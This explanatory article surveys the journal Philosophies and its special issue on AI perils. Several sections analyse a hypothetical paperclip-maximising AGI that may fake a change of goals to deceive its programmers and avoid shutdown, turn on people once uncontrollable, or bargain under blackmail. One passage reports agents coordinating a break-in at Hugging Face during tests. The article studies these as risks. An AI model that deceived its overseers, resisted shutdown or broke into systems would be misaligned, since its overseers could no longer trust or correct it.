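# Philosophies, the MDPI journal, and its papers on AI risk

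## The journal and its special issue on the perils of AI

*Philosophies* is an open-access philosophy journal that the Swiss publisher MDPI launched in 2016. Anyone can read its papers online for free. Its range is wide even for a philosophy journal, and the September 2021 issue alone has papers on Spinoza, climate justice, generative grammar and the sense of touch. Between December 2020 and October 2021, the journal published six papers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence in a themed collection, "The Perils of Artificial Intelligence", edited by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville.

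### The journal's mission and standing

Marcin Schroeder, a mathematician and professor emeritus at Akita International University in Japan, has been editor-in-chief since the first issue. He thinks that specialization has fragmented knowledge, that people in one field can no longer follow work in another, and that philosophy is the natural place to bring the fields back together. In *The Philosophy of Philosophies*, Schroeder (2024) calls this fragmentation dangerous because it hinders joint action against "all major threats to human existence and well-being". He does not mention AI there, but his view gives him a reason to welcome papers on AI as a possible threat to human existence, a subject that falls between computer science and philosophy.

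The same editorial sets a standard that may be hard for such papers to meet. Schroeder wants papers that connect two disciplines to show expertise in both, and he discourages work that is imaginative but lacks rigor. In his view, listing some philosophers in the introduction doesn't make a paper philosophical; it has to engage with their arguments. He thinks a proper thought experiment should work like Galileo's argument about falling bodies, which starts from accepted science and derives a contradiction with certainty. Few conclusions about a machine that nobody has built are that certain. But Schroeder also allows a weaker test, under which speculation is still valuable if it is consistent with current science, and papers on future AI can pass it. He wrote the editorial more than two years after the last of the six AI papers, though he insists that only the wording of the journal's criteria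 had changed.

Philosophies was slow to gain formal recognition. According to its *Journal History*, the Emerging Sources Citation Index, part of the Web of Science database, began to cover it in 2020, and Elsevier's database Scopus followed in 2021. The journal received its first CiteScore, 0.9, in 2022 and its first Impact Factor, also 0.9, in 2023. Both are averages of citations per paper; the Impact Factor is based on two years of papers and CiteScore on four. The journal had neither when the AI papers came out, so their authors cannot have chosen it for its citation record.

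The Impact Factor later dropped to 0.6 and stood at 0.7 in May 2026. In the same profile, *Philosophies MDPI* (2026), MDPI gives a "current" CiteScore of 1.4 in May 2026 and a CiteScore of 1.7 for 2025. Elsevier publishes each year's score in the middle of the following year, so 1.4 is almost certainly the score for 2024. These figures are low for medicine or computer science, but philosophers cite one another less, and a CiteScore of 1.1 for 2022 ranked the journal 161st of 762 philosophy journals.

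### How a special issue works

Readers pay nothing, so MDPI charges authors or their institutions 1,400 Swiss francs for each paper in *Philosophies*. This fee is called an article processing charge (APC).

A special issue is a themed collection of papers with its own call for submissions, led by an outside scholar who serves as guest editor. Schroeder describes the process at *Philosophies* as "grass-roots". Someone from the journal's readership proposes a theme, Schroeder or another member of the editorial board examines the proposal and the proposer's credentials, and the journal then announces the call with a deadline. Authors submit through MDPI's website. The editors make a preliminary check, then send the papers to referees for double-blind review, in which authors and referees do not learn each other's names. MDPI puts each paper online as soon as the editors accept it and adds it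 to the special issue's web page, so the six AI papers came out across five ordinary quarterly issues, alongside work on quite different subjects. In Philosophies' *10th Anniversary* (2026), Schroeder writes that special issues are meant to draw attention to important topics that might otherwise escape notice.

### Yampolskiy's call

Readers need a few terms to understand the call for papers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can do. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Value alignment means making an AI pursue goals that fit the values of those it affects. Controllability is whether people can reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, especially one more capable than they are. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic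 loss of future value, and a suffering risk is a risk of suffering on a vast scale.

In *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy presented the history of robots and AI as a history of attempts at control, from the Golem of Prague, the clay servant of Jewish legend, to military robots. He complained that progress in AI was getting plenty of publicity while safety and security were "insufficiently addressed". He wanted leading safety researchers to write on the control problem and related philosophical questions, and set a closing date of 1 December 2021.

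Yampolskiy's invitation asked for work on near-term issues such as bias, transparency and fairness, and on long-term ones such as value alignment and the controllability and predictability of superintelligent systems. He also suggested twenty topics. Some, such as ethics, security and verification, would be familiar to any lawyer or engineer. Others come from the literature on superintelligence, such as "boxing", which means keeping an AI cut off from the outside world, and "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own measure of success instead of doing its task. Yampolskiy assumed that there is a serious control problem to solve, but said he would welcome "non-traditional and contrarian views" of AI safety.

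### What appeared

Six papers came of it, about 110 pages by eight authors, with Yampolskiy as co-author of three.

The papers on long-term questions were more ambitious. James Miller, Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström opened the issue on 1 December 2020 with a paper on whether an AGI might rewrite its own goals to deal better with other agents. In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, Ziesche (2021) objected that researchers had tried to align AI only with human values, and extended the concepts of existential and suffering risk to animals. The last paper, *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021), appeared in October 2021. It borrowed a technique from theoretical computer science in which a weak "verifier" repeatedly questions a much more powerful "prover" to make the chance of being deceived arbitrarily small. Carlson hoped that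 people could use the technique to check an AGI, or that one generation of AGI could use it to check the next.

Two papers focus more on existing systems. Robert Williams and Yampolskiy applied theories of industrial accidents to AI failures. Nadisha-Marie Aliman, Leon Kester and Yampolskiy proposed an "observatory" for AI risks, whose staff would study past incidents and how each might have turned out worse. The same paper, however, also compares two long-term approaches to safety. The sixth paper, by Aliman and Kester, deals with deception in virtual reality.

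No paper in the issue is mainly about military AI, the off-switch, or bias and fairness, which Yampolskiy named first among the near-term issues, although the call listed all three. Six papers could hardly cover twenty topics, so these gaps do not mean much. The thin response to the invitation for contrarians is more interesting. None of the six papers sets out to show that the danger is exaggerated or that AGI is a long way off. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström dispute a strong version of a standard thesis in the field, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, but they add that "nothing in our analysis weakens arguments concerning the risks of AGI". Ziesche thinks that safety researchers worry about too few beings, which is not a reason to worry less. Skeptics may not have submitted papers, or their papers may have failed review, and the published list is not enough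 to tell which.

Williams and Yampolskiy's paper has 17,102 views and 27 citations, according to the contents page of Philosophies' *Volume 6, Issue 3* (2021). The journal averages fewer than three citations per paper, although many of its papers are newer and have had less time to be cited.

### Aliman and Kester on deception in virtual reality

The virtual-reality paper is the shortest of the six, at nine pages, and draws heavily on the philosophy of science. Aliman and Kester (2020), in *Facing Immersive "Post-Truth" in AIVR?*, begin with deepfakes and imagine what might follow them, a virtual world that someone builds with the help of AI to deceive the people inside it. They call this "immersive falsehood" and ask whether it would bring about the "post-truth" era that commentators were already speaking of.

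Aliman and Kester think not, and their first reason is that nobody ever had direct access to the truth. They draw on the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who holds that feelings affect what people perceive and also make them confident that they see the world as it is. Barrett also distinguishes physical reality, which exists regardless of who observes it, from social reality, which depends on shared concepts. Pluto exists whatever astronomers think of it, but they decide whether it counts as a planet. On this view, the brain is always constructing a kind of virtual world, constrained by the physical one. A virtual reality headset adds another layer of constraint, while the wearer's body remains in the physical world.

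The effect on truth therefore depends on what the word means. If it means consensus, immersive falsehood can do great harm, and Aliman and Kester accept that such falsehood could distort social reality and parts of democratic life. They prefer to reserve the word for science, where they follow Karl Popper. Observations never establish that a theory is true, just as no number of white swans proves that all swans are white. Science therefore does not lose a proof of its theories when observations are faked, because it never had one.

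This reply creates a new difficulty, which Aliman and Kester recognise. For Popper, science advances by refutation, as when one black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white. A forger who can invent or hide a black swan therefore attacks what Popper considers the strength of science. Aliman and Kester list targets including forensic and historical records, published experiments and people's own memories. To answer whether we have reached a "post-falsification" age, they appeal to the Duhem–Quine thesis, according to which no experiment refutes a hypothesis in isolation. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie with the hypothesis or with a background assumption, such as that the instrument worked or that a colleague reported honestly. Refutation was therefore never conclusive, and scientists have always needed repeated failures and a better rival before they dropped a theory. Immersive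 falsehood would give them more false background assumptions and slow them down, which Aliman and Kester regard as a difference of degree, not of kind.

This seems less comforting than Aliman and Kester suggest. Popper is right that observations do not prove a general theory, but many philosophers of science hold that they can make one more probable. If so, real observations do support theories, and a flood of convincing fakes weakens that support. The Duhem–Quine thesis also gives pessimists an argument, because if every test rests on background assumptions, many of which people accept on trust, then an attack on trust is an attack on every test. And a difference of degree may be enough to justify pessimism. If a court needed months to authenticate each recording, falsification would still be possible in principle, but the court could not do its job. Aliman and Kester have a good case against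 the claim that deception technology could abolish truth. The more common fear is that finding the truth will become too slow and expensive, and their argument does not show that the delay would be limited.

### Before and after

Yampolskiy had edited a similar special issue in 2019, with Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, for another MDPI journal, *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. MDPI reprinted its ten papers as a book, *Artificial Superintelligence*. In the preface, Yampolskiy and Duettmann (2020) argued that developers who race each other may cut corners on safety, and that coordination would let them slow down when necessary. The collection accordingly includes papers on forecasting, policymaking and what happens when several AI systems interact. The later issue in *Philosophies* deals much less with governments and companies and more with the machines themselves.

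Several of the people are the same. Carlson had proposed in 2019 to make AGI safe with distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, two years before turning to interactive proofs. Ziesche and Yampolskiy had written about the welfare of AI systems before Ziesche took up the interests of animals. Yampolskiy also helped to edit a special issue on superintelligence for *Informatica*, a journal outside MDPI. Carey, Maas and colleagues summarize that issue in *Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"* as four papers on strategy and three on directions for research. This suggests that a guest editor and some of his regular contributors brought AI risk to *Philosophies*, and that the journal's own editors did not plan it. That would fit Schroeder's account of special issues as proposals from below.

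After that issue, the journal continued to cover AI but turned to other topics. Guoping Du, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, edited a special issue titled *Selected Papers from Artificial Intelligence Philosophy Frontiers Forum 2022*, with a closing date of 1 September 2022. Du asked for work on algorithmic justice, trustworthy AI and AI art, but did not name control of AI as a theme. Du did mention that machines might displace people, but wondered whether merging with machines or moving into the metaverse could offer "new spaces to avoid elimination and enhance ourselves".

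In June 2025 the journal helped organize its first online conference, "Intelligent Inquiry into Intelligence", on both natural and artificial intelligence. It scheduled a second for 26–30 October 2026, on the philosophical unification of different forms of inquiry, which is Schroeder's old theme. *Philosophies* announced six special issues for its tenth anniversary, on subjects from Kierkegaard to the ontology of time. AI is a keyword in only one of them, the issue on aesthetics.

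## Would a superintelligent machine keep its goals?

Many arguments about the danger of superintelligence assume that an extremely intelligent machine could have a goal people would find pointless, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would keep pursuing it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) accept that an AGI could have such a goal but doubt that it would always keep it. They argue, mostly from game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose), that an AGI surrounded by other powerful agents may have good reason to rewrite its own goals.

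### Final goals and the orthogonality thesis

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means, as a chess player wants to capture the queen to reach checkmate. Economists represent an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For a paperclip maximiser, the standard example in this literature, utility depends only on the number of paperclips in existence.

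Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. This is usually called goal integrity. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching to thumbtacks can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, so it will nearly always stay with paperclips. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, compares this with offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking the pill.

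Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires goal integrity. They argue that by the time an agent fails to pursue a goal it has abandoned, it no longer has that goal, so it never neglects the means to a goal it holds. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of their paper gave the counterexample of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the wish to do so unless she presses a button on the first day. If she decides not to press it, she gives up a necessary means to her goal while she still has it. The critic seems to be right, since this looks like an ordinary failure of instrumental rationality. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also finds that instrumental rationality favours keeping one's desires, even if those desires are picked at random. Miller and colleagues need only the modest assumption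 that an agent judges a proposed change by the goal it has at the time.

The orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He says "more or less" to allow for exceptions, such as a mind that badly wants to be stupid and may not stay intelligent for long.

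Miller and colleagues find the orthogonality thesis ambiguous and distinguish two versions. In the weak version, more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible in at least one environment. In the strong version, more or less any pairing is compatible in every environment. They attack only the strong version. They accept that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could exist alone in the universe, but doubt that it would stay a pure paperclip maximiser among rivals.

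It is hard to find anyone who held the strong version. Yudkowsky claims only that such agents can exist somewhere in the space of possible designs. He too speaks of "strong" and "weak" forms, but his strong form is that the agent would need no extra complication or defect. Bostrom listed situations in which an agent would change its final goals on purpose, for example to win the trust of partners who can see those goals. He counted them as exceptions to goal integrity, not to the orthogonality thesis. The choice of label matters less than whether the mechanism works, and Miller and colleagues admit that their cases fit either description. They prefer to speak of orthogonality because whether an AGI changes its goal will usually depend on how intelligent it is.

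### When a change of goal pays

Miller and colleagues give three conditions. The AGI must expect to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it changes that function. It must care how other agents will treat it. And those agents must be able to observe its utility function, at least in part. According to the review report that MDPI published beside the paper, a referee found the relation between the conditions unclear. The authors then explained that only the expected gain is strictly necessary and sufficient. The other two matter because without them there will rarely be a gain.

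In the paper's main example, the programmers of a paperclip maximiser discover that it has raised itself to roughly human-level intelligence, and they fear that it will one day turn them into paperclips. They ask it what would calm their fears. The AGI considers promising to look after them, but it sees that its future self would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and that the programmers know this too. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' wishes.

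An example with invented numbers, not taken from the paper, shows why a paperclip maximiser might change its goal. Suppose it would make 1,000,000 paperclips with its original goal if left running, but there is a 90% chance that the programmers will switch it off. Its expected output is then 100,000 paperclips. Suppose that after a visible change of goal it would spend half its resources on the programmers and make only 500,000 paperclips if left running, but the chance of a shutdown would fall to 20%. Its expected output would then be 0.8 × 500,000, or 400,000, so it should make the change even if it counts only paperclips.

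With these assumptions, giving away half of the output is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the chance of survival, so an AGI that already has a better than even chance of staying on has nothing to gain. The AGI could also fake the change. If it kept its old goal and had a 40% chance of fooling the programmers, it would expect 0.4 × 1,000,000 paperclips, the same as from an honest change, and with any better odds it should lie. One referee asked why the AGI could not mislead people. In the published story, it considers doing so and decides that the risk of being caught is too high "given its current intelligence", but a more intelligent machine may well be a better liar. Miller and colleagues agree that a successful fake would serve an AGI better than a real change, and expect other agents to demand evidence that is hard to forge.

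### The goal or just the behaviour

Another referee thought the main idea was close to a contradiction. If some new behaviour would produce more paperclips, the AGI could adopt that behaviour and keep its goal, so the referee saw no reason for it to change its utility function.

Miller and colleagues added a reply to the paper, arguing that the best behaviour sometimes includes changing the goal. In their example, a villain holds a gun to your head and has a "neuroscanner" that reads your utility function. Unless you change it, the villain will shoot you and go on to destroy everything you value. Good behaviour alone will not help, because the villain is looking at the goal. In the second round of review, the referee accepted that this case seems to work but doubted that one could generalise from it.

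The doubt is reasonable, because few people have a neuroscanner or care about goals for their own sake. But the programmers in the story are in a different position from the villain. They would be content with good behaviour if they could be sure it would last. They fear the day when they can no longer switch the machine off, because an AGI that looks after them only as a means to paperclips will then stop doing so. This also answers the same referee's question of why their wishes could not remain an instrumental goal. Bostrom had warned of such a case, in which an AI cooperates for as long as cooperation serves its final goal and then takes a "sinister turn". A real change of goal would prevent the turn, so the programmers might insist on one.

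Other agents also have to be able to see the AGI's goals. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could show others its code, or that a group of AGIs could submit to a program that reads their code and reveals only their utility functions. Failing that, an agent's actions reveal much about its goals, and to hide them it would have to act against its own interests. Showing code helps only if the goal is written there in readable form. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion expects goals to emerge from a complex system, as in present-day deep learning, in which case the code may contain no readable goal. The referee who raised the point about behaviour also worried that an AGI able to edit its utility function might change it after others had read it. Miller and colleagues answer that its later changes would also be attempts to influence other agents, so those agents could partly predict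 them. This is weak reassurance, because a partner would be nervous if it predicted that the AGI would change its goal again whenever that was useful.

### Promises, threats and blackmail

The same logic applies to many kinds of bargain. Suppose an AGI promises Alice a reward for being nice to it. Once she has been nice, it gains nothing by giving her the reward, and Alice, who foresees this, is mean instead. A threat to punish her fails in the same way, because punishment uses resources and can't change what she has already done. If the AGI visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, both the promise and the threat become credible. Reputation can also help make them credible when agents deal with each other repeatedly. But an agent that can rewrite itself has less to lose from a ruined reputation, so others will rely on it less. And once everyone knows that an AGI could make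 itself honest, its failure to do so looks suspicious.

Honesty can also be a disadvantage, as Miller and colleagues illustrate with a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids only the fields when unsure. If the AGI defending the castle can lie, the attacker doesn't believe what it says and always raids the fields. If the AGI cannot lie, it announces when the castle is strong, so the attacker infers from silence that the castle is weak. The AGI then loses the castle half the time, whenever it is weak.

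A reader of Häggström (2020), *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, a blog post announcing the paper, suggested that the AGI could sometimes stay silent at random even when the castle is strong. If it does so half the time and the attacker knows this, silence means a weak castle with a probability of two thirds. If that still leaves the attacker unsure enough only to raid, the honest AGI keeps its castle and also escapes the raid a quarter of the time, so it does better than the liar. The AGI would have to commit itself to this policy, but a change of utility function provides that commitment. So the example does not show that an AGI should want to be able to lie.

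An agent can also benefit from being stubborn. If two agents must split $100 and get nothing unless they agree, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. If both are like this, they get nothing. An AGI could also discourage blackmail by visibly making itself hate giving in. But blackmail is hard to define. Miller and colleagues point out that a barista who refuses to hand over a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 is also making a demand backed by a refusal. In the oddest case, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies publicly makes itself loathe green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to torment it, which serves its original goal of maximising paperclips.

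### Commitment without a change of goal

Perhaps none of this requires an AGI to change its goal. A referee pointed to updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In the game with Alice, an ordinary agent decides whether to pay her after she has been nice, when paying no longer does any good, so it doesn't pay. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best from the start, which is to pay, because Alice is nice to agents who pay. It therefore keeps its word even without any special dislike of breaking it. The referee added that an AGI that understood this would probably rather adopt updateless decision theory than tamper with its utility function, and that this could undermine the whole argument.

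The authors replied that they had left the matter out. In the paper they mention that rival decision theories are probably relevant to cases such as blackmail, but "choose not to go down that rabbit hole".

Häggström returned to the question a year later in a reply to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who had argued that a superintelligence able to reflect on ethics would abandon a goal like making paperclips. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find if the maximiser refuses, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it obeys, so the maximiser obeys. Häggström adds in a footnote that the example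 seems to fail under functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory that was designed partly to make agents immune to such blackmail. He cites the 2020 paper for further examples, but concludes that superintelligent agents would change their final goals "rarely or never" outside special game-theoretic situations, whereas in 2020 he and his co-authors had written of "a vast number of situations" in which a change would benefit the agent.

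The objection covers the case of Alice. It could even cover the programmers, since an updateless paperclip maximiser would keep a promise to look after them if making and keeping it had been the best policy. But the programmers would have to verify how the machine makes decisions, which may be no easier than verifying what it wants, and they would have to trust a theory that philosophers still dispute. The objection also doesn't help against someone who cares about the goal itself. If the programmers will switch off any machine that has paperclips as its only final goal, whatever its decision theory, the machine's best policy is still to change the goal. The referee claimed only that updateless agents succeed "in some cases at least". Miller and colleagues have therefore shown that an AGI might change its goals, but not that this would be its usual way of making commitments.

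### From a lone AGI to thousands of rivals

How much an AGI must offer other agents depends on how powerful they are. If it is by far the most powerful agent, it can ignore the others and has no reason to change its utility function. People who fear a sudden takeover usually have this situation in mind, and the argument doesn't apply to it. If the AGI has a few strong rivals, it will probably modify its utility function somewhat, in ways that depend on how well it understands game theory.

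Miller and colleagues make their boldest claim about what they call a hyper-competitive environment. Many AGIs compete for resources that they need to survive. They all have the same technology, do not coordinate to limit the competition, and die if they fall slightly behind their neighbours. Every day each AGI meets another at random and plays a game in which cooperation would benefit both. Let *p* be the share of an AGI's utility function that serves to influence other agents, and 1 − *p* the share left for its other goals. If a higher *p* always brings in more resources, any AGI with a lower *p* than its neighbours dies, so each raises its own and *p* approaches one. The survivors have given up almost all their other goals, much as firms under perfect competition compete away their profits.

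The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the players can reliably signal cooperation only through their utility functions. Without it, an AGI could behave exactly like its competitors to survive and still care only about paperclips. The referee who had asked about behaviour also raised this objection, and thought the AGIs would come to behave alike without necessarily sharing the same goals.

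Even if every AGI gives up its old goal, they may not all adopt the same new one. Another referee objected that changes of goal could make agents' goals diverge, go on forever, or leave a jumble of special cases. The authors stressed in reply that convergence "is merely a possibility", and gave an example of how it could fail, with two possible utility functions, Aggressive and Passive. An aggressive AGI does well against a passive one, but two aggressive ones waste their resources fighting. Each utility function therefore does better when few AGIs have it, so the population settles into a mixture.

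The referee also noticed that convergence might undermine itself, since AGIs with the same utility function ought to be able to cooperate and could then end the competition that made them alike. Miller and colleagues answer that this depends on what the AGIs want. Two that both want more paperclips can work together, while two that each want to survive have the same kind of goal but are still rivals. That is a good answer, but it makes the claim of convergence less striking, because AGIs that each want their own survival still have different, conflicting goals.

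Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, later described the general question as where a changing goal can come to rest. Under the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is possible. If there is an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, only one is. Hyper-competition, if it worked as the 2020 paper suggests, would also lead to a single final goal, but nothing about the competition would make that goal good.

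### What happens to the old goals

When agents make deals, a goal that one of them partly gives up may survive in another. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts half of the other's goal. Each cares half as much about its original object, but between them they care about paperclips and thumbtacks as much as before. The referee who raised the problem of convergence called this a conservation of preferences, and the authors added a short section in which they concede that it "somewhat cuts against the spirit" of their conclusion.

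Nothing guarantees that it holds. An AGI that adopts a horror of blackmail, for instance, gives less weight to paperclips without passing any of that weight to another agent. In Miller and colleagues' continuation of the alliance story, a third, powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless the allies adopt its goals. By their new half-and-half standard, peace and a great many thumbtacks are worth a universe with no paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now works against its original goal, although it chose each step freely. To avoid this, it should have included in its first change a rule against any later change that would be worse by the standard of the original goal. But a partner has reason to distrust a machine that can still reject changes on behalf of its old goal, and the thumbtack maximiser would want a rule that protects thumbtacks.

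*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions the picture of an intelligent agent as an optimiser with one overriding goal. It argues that having many values keeps an agent adaptable in an unpredictable world. Having many values is not in itself a problem for Miller and colleagues' argument, because a utility function can give weight to many things, and their own paperclip maximiser ends up with several values. An agent whose values shifted with circumstances would be a greater problem, because it might have no stable goal by which to judge a proposed change.

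### Why the danger remains

The January 2020 preprint, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, did not have the word "strong" in its title, and its abstract did not mention the risks of AGI. A referee feared that people would cite the paper as a refutation of the orthogonality thesis and so as a reason not to worry, and the authors followed the referee's suggestion to rule out that reading in the abstract.

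The referee's reason was that bargaining among AGIs makes their starting goals more important. If powerful agents settle on an average of their goals, people's wishes count only if some powerful agent represents them. The referee compared building a paperclip maximiser to losing humanity's seat at the negotiating table. Even a small remaining weight on paperclips could mean a large loss, and the authors changed the end of their story to show this, at the referee's suggestion. In the revised ending, the AGI gives paperclips only a small percentage of its concern, but the resources it uses on them could have given trillions of people long and happy lives.

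The people in the story are also lucky to question the machine while they can still switch it off and it still thinks lying is too risky. If it had become dominant before they noticed, it would have had no reason to offer them anything. The pressure to change goals also applies to good goals. An AGI that began with a sincere concern for human welfare could trade some of it away for allies, or give it up under threat, for the same reasons that lead the paperclip maximiser to accommodate its programmers.

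## AI failures, the limits of control, and harm to non-humans

Miller and colleagues' paperclip maximiser is hypothetical, but by 2021 there were plenty of real AI failures to study. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) offer a way to judge how dangerous a system is before it fails. Their paper is the most practical in the special issue and takes most of its theory from research on accidents in nuclear plants, factories and the armed forces.

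### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both tightly coupled and complex will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads to the others before anyone can step in. In a complex one, the parts affect each other in ways the operators neither expect nor understand. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, a university is complex but loosely coupled, and a nuclear power station is both tightly coupled and complex. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they come from the structure of the whole system rather than from one broken part.

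Extra safety equipment can make things worse, because it adds parts that may mislead operators. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which confused the operators further. Reorganising the staff also has drawbacks. Central control makes a system simpler but couples its parts more tightly, while local control loosens the coupling but makes the system harder to follow. Perrow thought no organisation could have the benefits of both.

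High reliability theory begins with organisations that seem to go for very long periods without a major accident. Karl Weick and others attribute this to constant training, backup systems and a culture of vigilance. Staff make decisions locally but share goals and habits that come from the centre.

To reconcile normal accident theory with high reliability theory, Williams and Yampolskiy follow the management scholars Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, who thought that both sides had neglected time. Each safety measure is like a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that slowly move. Sooner or later the holes line up and an accident gets through, but this may take longer than the plant will ever operate, so it is more useful to ask how quickly an organisation gets worse. A good safety record makes people complacent, they find quicker ways to work, and their practice drifts away from the written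 procedures. This does no harm while the work is routine. But when an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again, they no longer know how, and a normal accident follows. High reliability theory describes the organisation before it has drifted far, and normal accident theory describes what happens afterwards.

This is plausible, but it makes high reliability theory very hard to refute. Whenever a reliable organisation has an accident, supporters of the theory can say it had already stopped being reliable, and Williams and Yampolskiy expect them to do so. A measure of drift would help, but the rating scheme Williams and Yampolskiy propose does not include one. The scheme describes a system at a single moment, although they say the danger grows as people's habits change.

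### Rating a system

The user of the scheme first assesses how likely humans are to be able to intervene. The user considers how long the AI's output takes to have an effect, how well people can see what is going on inside the system, how often they look, and how easily they could correct a failure. Visibility and ease of correction each get a score from 0 to 5.

Next, the user lists the AI's "targets", meaning the things it can affect. For an AI in a chemical plant, these might include a valve, the flow of liquid through it and the reaction downstream. The user estimates the worst possible damage for each target by imagining that a malicious person has taken over the AI. The user then rates coupling and complexity and looks up the risk of a system accident in a table.

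| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Another table combines the amount of energy in the system with the "knowledge gap", which is large when people use a technology widely before they understand it well. The result indicates how much damage to expect and whether the victims would be operators, other staff and users, bystanders or future generations.

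The user also rates the AI from 0 to 3 on its autonomy, the complexity of its goals, its ability to escape confinement and its resemblance to a human. Level 3 is for AGI and, where it applies, humans.

Rules then turn the ratings into advice. If the AI acts fast and people can't see what it is doing, it needs a monitor. If people can neither correct it easily nor take it offline, they need a backup that does not use AI. A serious risk to bystanders or future generations calls for an ethics committee. At level 2 on any of the four AI scales, the operators should treat the system as "a weak human adversary" for security purposes. At level 3, they should cut it off from outside networks.

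One of the case studies is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users soon manipulated into producing hate speech. Tay replied within seconds, and its engineers could see little of how it worked and could not read everything it wrote. Williams and Yampolskiy rate the risk of a system accident as catastrophic because a social network is both tightly coupled and complex, although the worst damage they foresee is to Microsoft's reputation. They recommend that a person check every tweet before Tay sends it. This would have prevented the incident, but requiring a person to approve each reply would defeat much of the purpose of a chatbot.

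The scores are not entirely consistent either. Tay gets only 2 out of 5 for ease of correction. The paper's definition calls for a high score if people can switch an AI off without disruption, and Williams and Yampolskiy say switching Tay off had no practical downside. If the scale's inventors have trouble applying it, two engineers may well rate the same system differently. The paper reports no trial with other users.

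A more serious problem is the use of energy to predict damage. This makes sense for a turbine, but computers count as low-energy, so software can never score above medium. Williams and Yampolskiy also rate HAL-9000, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Its control of life support gets the lowest damage score in the table, even though they put the worst case at four lives and $10 billion. The separate estimate of worst-case damage makes up for this, but only if the user can imagine what might go wrong. For a robot vacuum cleaner, Williams and Yampolskiy's worst case was a few hundred dollars' worth of broken furniture. They added a footnote about a similar robot that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, so that paramedics had to free her.

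The list of targets also rests on their premise that harm by current AI "is limited to power that we put directly in their control". That was reasonable in 2021 but is no longer true. During tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry into it by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Anyone applying the scheme today should therefore list what an AI could reach as well as what its operators have connected it to.

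### Accidents and malice

Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found some malicious intent in eight. In three, people manipulated social media systems to show unsuitable content or produce hate speech. Two were hacks and one was a fake video of a public official. In the remaining two, Williams and Yampolskiy thought the AI itself could count as malicious, though that seems the wrong word for either case. One was a video-game AI that exploited a bug to overpower human players, and the other was a set of Wikipedia bots that kept undoing each other's edits.

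They conclude that if these incidents are representative, fewer than one in ten AI failures involve malice. The incidents probably aren't representative, because people who deploy a faulty product often cannot hide the result, while a successful spy or fraudster has a strong reason to hide it.

In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2021) looked for reports from 2018 to 2020 and found many kinds of deliberate misuse. This was no doubt partly because their search terms included "deepfakes" and "attack". They classify each risk by whether someone intended harm and whether the risk arose before or after the AI went into use. A criminal who builds a tool to clone voices intends harm from the start (type Ia). Someone who tricks a self-driving car's cameras attacks a system already in use (Ib). Biased training data is an unintended fault from before release (Ic).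 Face recognition that failed on people wearing masks during the pandemic is an unintended failure after release (Id).

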